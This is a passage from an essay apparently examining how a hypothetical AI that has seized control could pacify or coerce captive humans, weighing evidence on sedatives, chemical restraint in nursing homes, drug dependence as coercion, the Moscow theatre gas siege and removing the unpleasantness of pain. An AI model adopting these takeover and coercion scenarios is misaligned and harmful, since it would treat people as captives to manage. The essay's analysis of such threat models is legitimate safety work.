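A controller that only needed people to stay put could use the sedating drugs doctors already have instead of copying the jewel wasp. Drugs can also give a controller power over people who stay alert, because someone who depends on a drug will do a great deal for the next dose, and whoever supplies it can set conditions.

### How drugs make people quieter

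Most common sedatives strengthen the effect of GABA, the main chemical messenger that brain cells use to inhibit one another. Cells throughout the brain then fire less readily, and the person becomes drowsy, forgetful and clumsy. Antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe mainly for schizophrenia, block dopamine receptors. Many of them also cause drowsiness, but even a person who is awake on an antipsychotic can do very little on their own initiative.

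In the early 1950s, French researchers trained rats to escape when a bell warned them of a shock. Rats given chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, tended to ignore the bell but still escaped once the shock began, so they could evidently still feel it and move away. A person in that state would be hard to control with threats.

Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, studied healthy volunteers, who had no illness that could explain the results. Twenty-five people took a dopamine-blocking drug for one week and a placebo for another, without knowing which was which. On the drug they spoke less and showed less emotion, and part of the brain's reward circuitry responded less when they won money. But they played the game for money just as quickly and accurately as before, and their scores for motivation and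 pleasure, taken separately, did not change significantly. A week on the drug had not measurably damaged a simple skill. Keeping a power station running for years would ask much more of them.

Patients who take antipsychotics for longer often describe a greater loss. Korošec Hudnik and Kosmačin (2024), in *Subjective discomfort and lack of volitional drive with neuroleptic pharmacotherapy*, interviewed a man who came off an antipsychotic over six months, after recovering from a single psychotic episode. While taking it, he had been much less willing to make an effort, even for activities he still found rewarding. He had lost much of the wanting but not the liking, which is the reverse of what happened to the rats that kept returning to the electrified rod.

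Larger groups show a similar pattern. In *The longitudinal effect of clozapine-associated sedation on motivation in schizophrenia*, Wolpe, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed 187 patients for an average of over two years and found that sedation, estimated from hours of sleep, reduced motivation and pleasure. Schizophrenia can also reduce both, so it helps to look at patients who lowered their dose of antipsychotics. In *Experiences of reduction and discontinuation of antipsychotics*, most of the patients interviewed during a trial of gradual reduction reported fewer ill effects. They commonly had more energy and thought more clearly, and some said their emotions were less blunted.

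*Intentional Non-Adherence in Schizophrenia* (2025), a man's account of his own treatment for schizophrenia, adopts a definition of sedation as "the slowing, or closing down, of emotion and cognition". A sedated captive might suffer less if this dulled fear and grief as well as joy, but the same drugs can also cause a form of suffering that the person did not have before.

### Akathisia

Akathisia is a feeling of inner restlessness and an inability to keep still. People with it may pace, rock or shift from foot to foot. Eamon, a 35-year-old Australian interviewed for *Unravelling subjectivity, embodied experience and (taking) psychotropic medication* (Flore, Kokanović and colleagues, 2019), described running so far one day that he no longer knew where he was.

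Some of the clearest descriptions of akathisia come from people who took reserpine, a drug that depletes dopamine, in the 1950s for high blood pressure rather than mental illness. *Antidepressants and Violence* quotes reports of one patient who became anxious and weepy on the first day and panicked so badly on the second night that the doctors stopped the drug. Others said they did not feel like themselves and were afraid of their own impulses. Researchers have linked akathisia to both suicide and violence, so a drug given to keep people calm could have the opposite effect.

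Nobody knows precisely how common akathisia is. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* (2026) gives estimates from 8% to 76% of medicated patients. *Aripiprazole- and Lurasidone-Induced Akathisia* (2025) puts the rate at up to 20–30% on older antipsychotics and 15–25% on one group of newer ones. Osugo and colleagues found it in healthy volunteers as early as a week in.

Carers can mistake akathisia for the agitation they were trying to treat and give more of the drug that caused it. A patient too stiff or drowsy to pace might feel the restlessness without showing it. A controller that judged only by movement would count this patient as a success.

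### Chemical restraint in care homes

Chemical restraint is medication that staff give to make someone easier to manage, not to treat an illness. The best evidence about it comes from American nursing homes, where many residents, like kept humans, cannot leave and rely on the institution for everything.

In an average week, nursing homes gave antipsychotics to more than 179,000 people who had no diagnosis the drugs were approved to treat, according to Human Rights Watch's *They Want Docile* (2018). Most of these people had dementia. The researchers visited 109 homes and interviewed 323 people, including 74 residents. They mostly picked homes with above-average use of the drugs, so the interviews are better evidence of what can happen in such homes than of how often it happens.

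One social worker said that a common reason for prescribing the drugs was that a resident constantly cried out for help. Madeline C., 86, said that being on the drugs was very traumatic: "I would just shut off and not say anything." The silence that made her easy to look after was part of what distressed her. Walter L., 81, said that the drugs left him unable to talk or think. When he asked not to have them, he said, staff tried to make him accept this direct control by threatening to remove him from the home.

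Official figures suggest that the practice has declined. The share of long-stay nursing home residents on antipsychotics fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025, according to the *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, published by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. But the homes report this data themselves. A newer measure that also uses insurance claims would raise the national figure from 14.64% to 16.98%, according to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025).

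Nursing homes can also keep residents out of the statistics on antipsychotic use by diagnosing them with schizophrenia, because the statistics exclude people with that diagnosis. Federal investigators found that some homes had used it to mask misuse of the drugs (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia*, 2026). The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), an advocacy group, says that the government withholds a home's raw figures when a category contains one to ten residents. Other drugs are involved too. Rau (2026), in *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients*, cites an estimate that one in four Medicare patients with dementia receives a potentially inappropriate prescription for an antipsychotic or another drug that acts on the brain.

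A companion investigation, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), reviewed inspections of 40 homes. The sample was not representative, but the inspectors had watched staff, read records and talked to residents, and their cases show what behavior the drugs were used to suppress. One woman shouted at night when staff took a long time to answer her call light, and the home medicated her for shouting. A man kept trying to get back into bed after staff put him in his wheelchair, so they gave him a drug to calm him down. Another man seemed more agitated than usual, and his doctor increased his antipsychotic before anyone discovered he had pneumonia. He came back from hospital treatment singing, but nobody reviewed the higher dose.

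In these cases the drug quieted the complaint without addressing its cause. Gentler methods sometimes worked better. A 102-year-old woman who fought the staff when they changed her cooperated if a nurse explained what was happening, and a woman who hated the shower spray was much calmer when staff poured the water from a cup. One director of nursing said that medication came first because it was "fastest and easiest". A controller would also compare methods mainly by how much staff time they take. An AI with plenty of robots could explain everything to everyone, so it might have less reason to sedate people than a short-staffed nursing home does.

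Some residents do hurt people. Rau describes Marjorie Tingley, an 85-year-old in Michigan who hit, kicked or elbowed aides on at least ten days in one month, usually while they were washing or dressing her. The home wanted to sedate her, but her sons objected. The American Psychiatric Association accepts antipsychotics for people with dementia when symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing and other methods have failed, though it considers the benefits small at best.

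### Deaths and falls

Antipsychotics also make people with dementia more likely to die. The warning that American regulators require on the label, which Human Rights Watch reproduces, is based on 17 trials comparing newer antipsychotics with a placebo. In a typical ten-week trial, about 4.5% of patients on the drug died, compared with about 2.6% of those on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 50 people treated. The deaths were mostly from heart problems or infections.

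Mok, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple adverse outcomes associated with antipsychotic use in people with dementia*, used the medical records of 173,910 people in England. In the first 90 days after starting an antipsychotic, 4.48% of patients developed pneumonia, against 1.49% of similar patients not taking one. Strokes were 61% more frequent during use, and fractures were 43% more frequent. Falls probably caused many of the fractures, since the drugs can make people drowsy, stiff and faint.

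The comparison in England used patient records, which can make an illness that prompted a prescription look like an effect of the drug. For example, the pneumonia of the man who came back singing probably caused the agitation that led to his higher dose, but in the records the drug would seem to have come first. Mok's team adjusted for many differences between the patients and found no increase in appendicitis or gallbladder inflammation, which the drugs should not cause. But that check would not detect an infection that had prompted the prescription. Records-based research on deaths is mixed. In *The consequences of antipsychotic medication use for people living with dementia* (2026), five of nine studies that compared users with non-users found the risk of death 14% to 20% higher, and the other four found no significant difference. The trials are stronger evidence because they assigned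 the drug at random.

Kept humans might be younger and healthier than these patients, so their risk would probably be lower, but those held for life would eventually grow old.

### Medicated animals

Zoos and marine parks also give psychiatric drugs to captive animals. In 2014, court documents from a dispute over the orca Ikaika showed that SeaWorld had given some of its orcas benzodiazepines, the family of sedatives that includes Valium. SeaWorld said it used the drugs rarely and only for clinical reasons. The same year, an aquarium in Scarborough, England, put its Humboldt penguins on antidepressants after weeks of wind and rain had upset them. Laurel Braitman's book *Animal Madness* (2014) collects many other cases. Nobody keeps a full count, because zoos do not generally have to publish what they prescribe.

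The drugs can change behaviour. In 1996, a team working with the Calgary Zoo reported on a polar bear that paced compulsively. The bear, presumably kept in the same small enclosure throughout, stopped pacing while it was on an antidepressant and started again some time after the treatment ended.

It is unclear whether the bear felt better. Repetitive behaviour like this usually develops in poor surroundings, so its disappearance might mean the bear was less distressed. But Georgia Mason and Naomi Latham argued in a 2004 review that repetitive behaviour can also help an animal cope. Among animals in the same poor environment, those that pace or sway are sometimes better off than those that sit still. A drug that stopped the pacing without easing the distress could therefore deprive the bear of a way to cope.

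Researchers could learn more by measuring stress hormones or by testing whether a medicated animal still works to get out of its enclosure. They could also test whether it treats an ambiguous signal as a sign of something good or bad, since distressed animals tend to expect bad outcomes. Zoos that medicate an animal seldom run such tests and usually report only that it stopped pacing.

### The Moscow theatre siege

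In *Brave New World*, the police spray rioters with soma and nobody dies. Russian security forces tried something similar in October 2002, after Chechen militants had held more than 700 people in a Moscow theatre for three days. They pumped in a gas containing a powerful opioid, waited for it to knock everyone out, and stormed the building. The Moscow Times (2011) puts the deaths at 130, most of them from the gas. *Beware the Siren's Song* (Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis, 2003) estimates that the gas killed over 15% of the hostages, and adds that the security forces killed all the captors while they lay unconscious.

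A sedative strong enough to put nearly everyone in a crowd to sleep will stop some people's breathing. People near a vent inhale more than people in a far corner, and the old, the very young and the ill are more sensitive than healthy adults. If some people inhale three times as much as others, and some are three times as sensitive, the effect on one person can be nine times the effect on another. An anaesthetist avoids this by treating one patient at a time, watching that patient's breathing and taking it over if it fails, but nobody can do that for a whole crowd.

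The rescue made things worse. Relatives of the dead alleged that rescuers had laid unconscious hostages on their backs, where some choked, according to E-Law Resources' *Finogenov v Russia*. Drivers did not know which hospital to go to, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas but found that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the rescue badly.

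Better planning would have saved some of them, but probably not all. Issues in Science and Technology's *"Nonlethal" Chemical Weapons*, drawing on the work of Klotz and colleagues, estimates that such agents would kill 10–20% of the people exposed, even on optimistic assumptions. The Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Toxic Chemicals as Weapons for Law Enforcement* similarly finds no technical line between "incapacitating" and lethal chemicals, because the severity of the effect depends on the dose.

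Governments have since tried to close the loophole that let police forces develop these weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of toxic chemicals in war but makes an exception for law enforcement. In December 2021, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decided that the exception does not cover spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (OPCW, 2021), lists 52 co-sponsors. It passed by 85 votes to 10, according to *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (Lokmat Times).

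Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy complained to TASS that the decision did not specify the chemicals and that about 10,000 substances might qualify. Three years earlier, Russia had argued that the convention did not regulate such use, according to a paper published by the OPCW (2024). The decision deals with spraying, so it would not stop a prison from sedating inmates one by one.

A controller with enough machines could also sedate people one by one and monitor each person's breathing. That would avoid most of the deaths, but it would require something like a hospital ward for everyone kept sedated. The controller would be most likely to use the Moscow method in a revolt, when it wanted to stop many people at once.

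### Dependence and withdrawal

Sedation keeps a person quiet through the drug's direct effects, whereas dependence gives the controller power through the withdrawal that begins when the drug runs out.

Tolerance is the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated use. It develops partly because the brain adjusts to counter the drug. Opioids, for example, quieten nerve cells that keep the body alert, and over weeks those cells become more excitable to compensate. If opioid use then stops, the cells become overactive and the person goes into withdrawal, with anxiety, sleeplessness, sweating, aches and vomiting that usually last several days. Alcohol and many sedatives strengthen inhibition throughout the brain, so stopping them suddenly can cause seizures and sometimes death.

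An example with invented numbers shows how this creates a threat. Suppose a drug at first makes a person feel 10 units better than normal, and after some months the brain's adjustments take away 8. The person now feels only 2 units better than normal with the drug, and 8 units worse than normal without it. Losing the drug would still make the person feel 10 units worse, even though it gives much less pleasure than it used to. The controller can impose that loss without injuring anyone, by withholding the drug.

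In his essay on coercion, Nozick describes a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for money but one day says he will supply them only if the addict beats someone up. This is a threat because it leaves the addict worse off than in the normal course of events, in which he can buy the drugs. A stranger who made the same proposal might only be making an offer. A controller that supplied its captives with drugs every day would be in the dealer's position, except that it would also have made them dependent.

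The person obeys to avoid the suffering of withdrawal, so this is pain-based coercion too, and it can also punish the obedient. Ten units of withdrawal would be more than enough to enforce the earlier task that fails a fifth of the time through bad luck, but a worker who always obeyed would still go through withdrawal in one period out of five. Withdrawal also lasts for days whatever the offence, and someone who is shaking and vomiting cannot repair anything.

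### Wine, coca and heroin

Wine farmers in South Africa's Western Cape paid labourers partly in cheap wine for about three centuries. Under this "dop" system, workers got wine at intervals through the working day. The law banned it around 1960, but enforcement was weak, and surveys in the 1990s still found it on some farms. Leslie London, a public-health researcher in Cape Town, described it in 1999 as a means of social control as well as a form of pay. The wine cost the farmer little, and a worker who depended on it had a strong reason not to leave, particularly when the family's house came with the job.

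The damage has outlasted the system. In 2000, Philip May and colleagues reported that between 40.5 and 46.4 of every 1,000 young schoolchildren in one wine-growing community had fetal alcohol syndrome, a set of lifelong disabilities caused by drinking during pregnancy. It was the highest rate reported anywhere at the time. Poverty and weekend drinking contributed, so the figure does not measure the effect of wage-wine alone. The evidence that wine attracted and held workers is also stronger than the evidence that farmers withheld it as a punishment. The system suited employers who needed workers for picking and pruning and could tolerate their often being drunk.

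Coca served a different purpose at the silver mines of Potosí, where unfree workers carried the ore. Chewing the leaves dulls hunger and tiredness, which were both severe at the mines' altitude of over 4,000 metres. Some churchmen wanted to ban coca as a relic of pagan religion, but colonial officials allowed the trade and taxed it. José de Acosta, a Jesuit who had lived in Peru, wrote in 1590 that Potosí consumed about 95,000 baskets of coca a year, worth more than half a million pesos.

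Coca is weaker evidence for control by dependence than its place in such histories suggests. People who chew the leaf do not generally suffer severe withdrawal, and thousands of men went to the mines each year because the mita, a compulsory labour draft, forced them to. Coca helped them endure the work. A controller might prefer it to wine because it let people do more instead of less. But a worker whose hunger is dulled still needs food, and loses a warning that the body is failing.

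The clearest cases of withdrawal as a threat come from sex trafficking. Jeremy Mack, a trafficker in Ohio, gave women heroin without charging them, then told them they owed him for it and made them sell sex to pay off the debt. If they refused, he withheld the drug and let them get sick. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2015. In such cases, American law counts threats of serious harm as coercion, even if the threatened harm is not a beating.

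Laura Lederer and Christopher Wetzel (2014) questioned about a hundred American survivors of sex trafficking. Some 84% had used drugs, alcohol or both while traffickers controlled them, and about 28% said they had been forced to use drugs. The first figure does not measure control through drugs, because many people in that situation take drugs to cope or were already addicted when the trafficker found them. The survivors had come through support organisations and may not be typical. There is no reliable estimate of how many trafficking victims worldwide are controlled through drugs.

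Traffickers who withhold drugs also tend to use violence, debt and isolation, either because they find dependence insufficient or because they see no reason to rely on only one method.

### Better drugs and a secure supply

Sedation keeps people quiet but makes them less capable, and dependence still coerces them through pain, in the form of withdrawal. A defender of control by drugs could reply that these are faults of crude drugs and unreliable suppliers. A superintelligent controller might invent a drug that calmed people without dulling them, and might never let the supply fail.

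Some evidence supports the part about supply. Doctors treat heroin addiction with methadone, another opioid, which patients take regularly to prevent withdrawal. They remain dependent, but many hold jobs and raise children. Luis Sordo and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of methadone patients and found about 11 deaths per 1,000 people per year during treatment and 36 after it stopped. The patients who left may have differed in other ways, and many of the deaths came from a return to street drugs. Still, a dependent person with a steady supply can evidently live fairly well, at least when the supplier is trying to help. But some patients call methadone "liquid handcuffs" because they have to keep going back to the clinic for it.

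The part about better drugs has less support. Osugo and colleagues gave a second group of 25 volunteers a newer type of antipsychotic, which partly activates dopamine receptors instead of blocking them. It did not significantly reduce their motivation, pleasure or emotional expression, but it did cause akathisia and stiffness, much as the older type did. The two drugs also did not differ to a statistically significant degree in overall emotional and motivational symptoms, so the newer one may be less of an improvement than it looks. Humans invented these drugs, and an AI could probably find better ones. But a better drug would have to remove the urge to resist without reducing the initiative that skilled work requires, and both may depend on the same dopamine signals.

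The reply also assumes that the controller wants to prevent suffering and not just trouble. A controller that cared only about output would supply a drug that kept its engineers alert, but it would gain nothing from curing a restlessness that did not affect their work. It would also have to give up the threat of withholding doses, which takes no effort to maintain. The women whom Mack controlled could hope to find another dealer, but kept humans would have only one supplier, and they would know that it could withhold a dose even if it never had.

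## Removing the unpleasantness of pain

Sedatives take away initiative along with distress, so a controller that wanted alert captives might look for a way to remove only the unpleasantness of pain. Ideally, captives would still notice that a hand was burning, but the burn wouldn't feel bad. Some patients describe roughly this condition after brain damage, surgery or morphine, and philosophers have argued for years about whether to breed farm animals with it.

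### Sensing pain and minding it

The brain handles these two sides of pain in partly different places. The somatosensory cortex, which maps the surface of the body, registers where a pain is, how strong it is and whether it stabs or burns. *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) reviews evidence linking the unpleasantness to the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain where the two hemispheres meet, and the insula, a fold hidden in each hemisphere.

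In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnotic suggestion to make the same painful heat feel either more or less unpleasant to volunteers. Activity in the anterior cingulate changed with the unpleasantness, but activity in the somatosensory cortex did not. Two years later, Markus Ploner and colleagues described a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex who felt something vaguely unpleasant but could not say where it was or what it was like. A controller would want the reverse, a person who can locate and describe a pain without finding it unpleasant.

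People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, say they feel pain but are not distressed by it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928. Their patient could tell sharp from dull all over her body, but she barely reacted when they pricked or pinched her or struck her with hard objects, and she never tried to get away. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of known cases at about 30. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six of them in a 1988 report, which Gerrans (2024) discusses in *Pain suffering and the self*. The six patients did not pull away from painful stimuli or react normally to threatening gestures, and five of them also ignored verbal threats. The patients also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

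Someone who had lost only the unpleasantness of pain would still have a reason to duck a punch, since a punch can break a nose. The philosopher Colin Klein therefore suggests that people with asymbolia have become detached from their pain, as if it were not theirs. Gerrans largely agrees and quotes a person with a related condition whose pain felt "as if it were somebody else's". If Klein is right, asymbolia takes away more than suffering, and a kept human in that state might not care what happened to their own body.

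Morphine has a milder effect. Patients often say that the pain is still there but bothers them less, and low doses mainly suppress activity in the regions that researchers associate with unpleasantness. But *Synapse-specific opioid modulation of thalamo-cortico-striatal circuits* notes that opioids also blunt the sensation itself, so morphine does not reduce the unpleasantness alone. It also causes dependence.

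Surgeons have tried to make the separation permanent. Some treated severe pain with lobotomy, which cuts connections to the front of the brain. Patients said afterwards that the pain was as strong as before. They still flinched, sometimes more than they used to, but neither the pain nor the prospect of it troubled them. Cingulotomy, a more limited operation, destroys a small part of the anterior cingulate. According to *The cingulum*, a review of such operations, some patients said afterwards that the pain did not "worry them". *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* reports that 67% of 224 patients had significant relief after the operation, as did 56% of the 156 whom doctors followed for at least three months.

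Most of this evidence is poor. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues point out in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015) that most of the studies were badly controlled. In a later study, most patients reported only mild improvement after a year and were still in significant pain. Only two studies had tested a cingulotomy patient with measured amounts of painful heat, and in both the patient rated the heat as more intense and more unpleasant after the operation. They also note that nobody has replicated Berthier's findings on asymbolia after insula damage, and that he tested his patients soon after their strokes.

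### Roger in the ice water

Feinstein's team studied a man they call Roger. When he was 28, a viral infection destroyed 99% of his anterior cingulate, about 90% of his insula and all of his amygdala, on both sides of the brain. It left him with severe amnesia but normal intelligence and speech. If these regions produce the unpleasantness of pain, Roger should not have minded pain.

When he was 55, the researchers asked him to keep a hand in water for as long as he could. A curtain hid the water, and they did not tell him whether it would be warm or at freezing point. He kept his hand in the warm water until they stopped him. He lasted an average of 87 seconds in the ice water, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His ratings reached the top of the scale in three of the four cold trials, his heart rate rose, and he shouted "I want it out!" He also understood the distinction the researchers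 were testing. He told them that pricking his finger for a diabetes test was painful but did not bother him much because he had to do it.

Feinstein and colleagues conclude that a person can suffer from pain without any of these regions, which may normally help keep pain under control. They also think Roger's brain may have rewired itself in the 27 years since his illness, because minding pain is so important for survival. Roger is only one patient, and most of the healthy men were much younger. But if brains can do this, an operation's effect might fade over the years, as an electrode's can.

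*Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review from October 2025, still states that damage to the cingulate reduces the emotional side of pain but spares the sensory side. Both findings could be true if the cingulate normally produces the emotional side of pain and other regions can take over that role.

### More precise attempts in mice

In mice, researchers can target particular types of cell instead of destroying a whole brain region. To judge how much a mouse minds a pain, they often give it a painkiller in one chamber and see whether it comes to prefer that chamber, since a mouse that is not distressed has little reason to do so.

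In *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness*, Juarez-Salinas, Braz and colleagues (2019) studied mice with nerve pain from a chemotherapy drug. They transplanted cells that quieten neighbouring cells into the front part of the cingulate. The mice lost their preference for the chamber they associated with a painkiller, apparently because the pain had stopped bothering them. But when the transplanted cells also filled the back part of the region, the pain bothered the mice as before. This unexpected result suggests that quietening too much of the cingulate can undo the benefit.

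Newer studies have found cells that affect both the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness. In *Gustatory thalamic neurons mediate aversive behaviors* (2025), silencing a group of cells in the thalamus made mice try less often to escape painful heat and also made them less sensitive to touch. In *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain* (2026), silencing certain cells in the prefrontal cortex of male mice made the animals more sensitive to pressure and heat, while activating those cells relieved several aspects of pain. A drug or implant based on either discovery would probably dull some sensation along with the suffering, which might matter to someone who works with their hands.

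### Children who feel no pain

Being unable to feel any pain is dangerous. Some people are born this way because mutations in a gene called SCN9A disable a channel that their nerves need to signal injury. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the wounds. She later injured her tongue in the same way and scraped her feet raw while learning to walk. At four, she broke a bone in her foot. Because she was not in pain, doctors mistook the redness for an infection and did not X-ray the foot for weeks.

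Such injuries add up, and according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, they help to shorten affected children's lives. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* (2025) reports on ten children with nerve disorders at two Paris hospitals, six of whom could not feel pain from birth. The ten had multiple fractures, dislocated joints and dying bone, often after minor accidents that nobody had noticed. Careful medical attention can help people who cannot feel pain live longer, according to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues, 2024). By the age of five, the British girl had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her.

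A controller could presumably provide that attention with sensors that detected a burn or a fracture before the person did. But it would have to do so for life, and any comparison with threats should include the resources this would take.

The girl also gets upset when she sees blood. In a 2009 brain-imaging study, people born unable to feel pain showed normal activity in the insula and cingulate when they watched others being hurt. They can evidently be distressed by an injury without feeling it.

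### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, was in her mid-sixties when doctors realised that she hardly felt pain. At 66 she needed only paracetamol after a thumb operation that is normally very painful. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues investigated her history in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019). Her badly worn, arthritic hip had not hurt. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed a burn, and hot Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression and said that she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. She also forgot words in mid-sentence and mislaid her keys.

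The researchers traced this to two differences in her DNA. An enzyme called FAAH breaks down anandamide, a chemical made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. She is also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA from a neighbouring gene, which the team named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four other people. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that deleting the same stretch of DNA from human kidney cells reduced the activity of the FAAH gene by about half.

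In *Profile* (Alexander, 2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a woman who appears incapable of any form of suffering. After her first husband killed himself, she went back to work the day after the funeral. She was not cold, however. She was known for her patience with difficult pupils, and she goes to protests and cries at sad films.

"Incapable" is too strong for the evidence, which consists mainly of her own account and two short questionnaires about the previous two weeks. Because she has always felt this way, she also has no ordinary grief to compare with her own. She doesn't simply sense pain without minding it, since tests found that her hands and feet were less sensitive than normal to painful heat. She has also had a job, a family and the freedom to leave the house, so nobody knows how she would feel after ten years in a cell.

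Cameron's genes also may not have the same effect in other people. Her son, who has the deletion but not the variant, is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and feel pain normally. This pattern fits the theory, but it comes from only one family. Alexander reports that a Twitter user searched UK Biobank, a large database of British volunteers, and found a few people with both of Cameron's mutations, none of whom was unusually resistant to pain. The analysis was informal, but reported links between single genes and striking traits have often failed to replicate.

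Drugs that block FAAH have not reproduced her condition either. One from Pfizer raised anandamide about tenfold but did not relieve knee arthritis. In a 2016 trial of another, one volunteer died and five others went to hospital, though Mikaeili and colleagues say that later research attributed the harm to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

The Far Out Initiative, a small company that wants to abolish involuntary suffering, set out in 2023 to copy Cameron's condition in adults and livestock, but abandoned the plan in 2026. The company's *An Update* (2026) argues that her whole brain developed under unusual chemistry from the embryo onwards, and that treating an adult cannot recreate that history. It adds that the old plan, if carried through, would have produced a sedated population rather than a flourishing one. The developmental explanation is plausible, but the company has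 not tested it, and the mutations might instead matter less than hoped.

### Livestock that would not mind

The most detailed arguments for removing pain from captives are about farm animals. Shriver, who later commented on Neiry's cows, argues that people should prevent unnecessary suffering when they can, that factory farms cause a great deal of it, and that too few people will give up meat to end it. Americans ate 190 pounds of meat each in 1975, the year the philosopher Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, and 222 pounds in 2007. Shriver concludes that if farmers could replace their animals with ones that did not mind pain, and customers would eat them, farmers should do so because it would reduce suffering. He calls several of his premises empirical guesses and would prefer that people stop eating factory-farmed meat.

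Shriver relied on two experiments with genetically altered mice. In one, the mice lacked two enzymes that help to strengthen connections between brain cells after an injury. They reacted normally to brief heat but licked a paw much less than other mice in the hours after an irritating injection. When the researchers restored the missing chemistry in the cingulate alone, the licking returned. In the other experiment, mice without a protein called P311 responded normally to heat and pressure but did not learn to avoid a place where they had been in pain. An animal that cannot learn this will hurt itself more often. Shriver replied that a sow or a calf in a small pen has few ways to hurt itself, but a person working among machines would have more.

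Shriver also cites studies in which mammal mothers without a cingulate stopped responding to the cries of their young. He mentions this as a possible benefit, because dairy cows show distress when farmers take away their calves. In a human parent, the same change would prevent grief by removing part of the attachment to the child.

Thompson (2008), in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, discusses a case that does not depend on a theory of pain. Hens in crowded sheds peck at one another, sometimes fatally, and hens blind from birth seem to do it less. Blind hens might therefore fare better there than sighted ones, yet most people think it would be wrong to breed them for this purpose. Thompson finds that mainstream views about what people owe to animals support the arguments for such "disenhancement" well. Critics have not found an equally solid basis for their intuition that it is wrong,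 and many of their arguments assume their conclusion.

One objection to blind hens appeals to animal integrity, the idea that people should not disrupt an animal's wholeness or its species' natural way of living, even when the animal feels no worse for it. On this view, a blind hen has lost something that belongs to being a hen. Singer and Jim Mason replied to a similar complaint about unnaturalness by pointing to turkeys whose breasts are so large that they can reproduce only by artificial insemination. If integrity rules out blind hens, it also rules out most modern poultry. A defender of integrity can condemn the turkeys too, but then the objection no longer explains why blind hens seem especially bad.

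Others object on the basis of rights. Tom Regan held that animals have a right to respectful treatment, which a farmer violates by using them as things, whether or not they suffer. Shriver answers that if the farms will continue anyway, it is better to violate the animals' rights without also making them suffer. This answer applies to kept humans only if the controller would never have released them or improved their lives.

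Many campaigners reject that assumption for farms. Animal Equality discusses a suggestion that pigs could be gene-edited to have no tails, so that farmers would no longer need to cut them off. Farmers do this because pigs in bad conditions bite one another's tails out of frustration and boredom. Tailless pigs would be just as frustrated, but the farm would have one less reason to give them more space. A letter to a newspaper, reprinted in *Letters on Shriver* (Kazez, 2010), predicted that "barbaric treatment" would become acceptable if animals felt less pain. The philosopher Jean Kazez had also warned, in *knock out meat continued* (Kazez, 2009), that handlers would become rougher if they believed animals felt less pain. Animals thought unable to suffer would have less protection from people's mistakes.

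Shriver shares the worry about handlers and endorses the philosopher Bernard Rollin's rule that engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock. A regulator might enforce such a rule on a farm, but kept humans would have to rely on the controller to enforce it against itself. How much they would lose if their conditions became entrenched would depend on why the controller kept them. An indifferent controller would not have responded to their pain anyway. But if it cared slightly, or if an outside buyer paid it to keep them free of pain, removing the pain might satisfy the controller or the buyer without any improvement to the cells.

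So far, gene editing on farms has mostly had other aims. CSIRO's *Gene editing applications in livestock* describes pigs that resist a major viral disease as by far the most successful example of editing against disease. The Ecologist's *Gene edited meat 'on dinner plates soon'* (2026) reports problems in New Zealand trials. One edited calf was born blind, possibly because of the edit, and a campaigner against the technology says the official reports also describe deformities and fused organs. The Food Values Research Group's *Guidance Memo on gene editing and animal welfare* (2023) concludes that gene editing is unlikely to be the best solution to many farm welfare problems in poorer countries.

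### Altering someone or creating someone

A farmer who blinds a sighted hen takes something from her, but a farmer who breeds from blind stock produces a different hen, who never had sight and would not otherwise have existed. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say the farmer has harmed her. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it also applies to people. Editing an embryo is a harder case, because the same embryo might have grown into a person who minded pain.

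An adult who has had a cingulotomy remembers what pain was like before and can say whether it bothers them less. That evidence isn't available from a person created without the capacity for unpleasant pain, or from creatures like the ones that the AI in *AI 2027* designs to replace humans.

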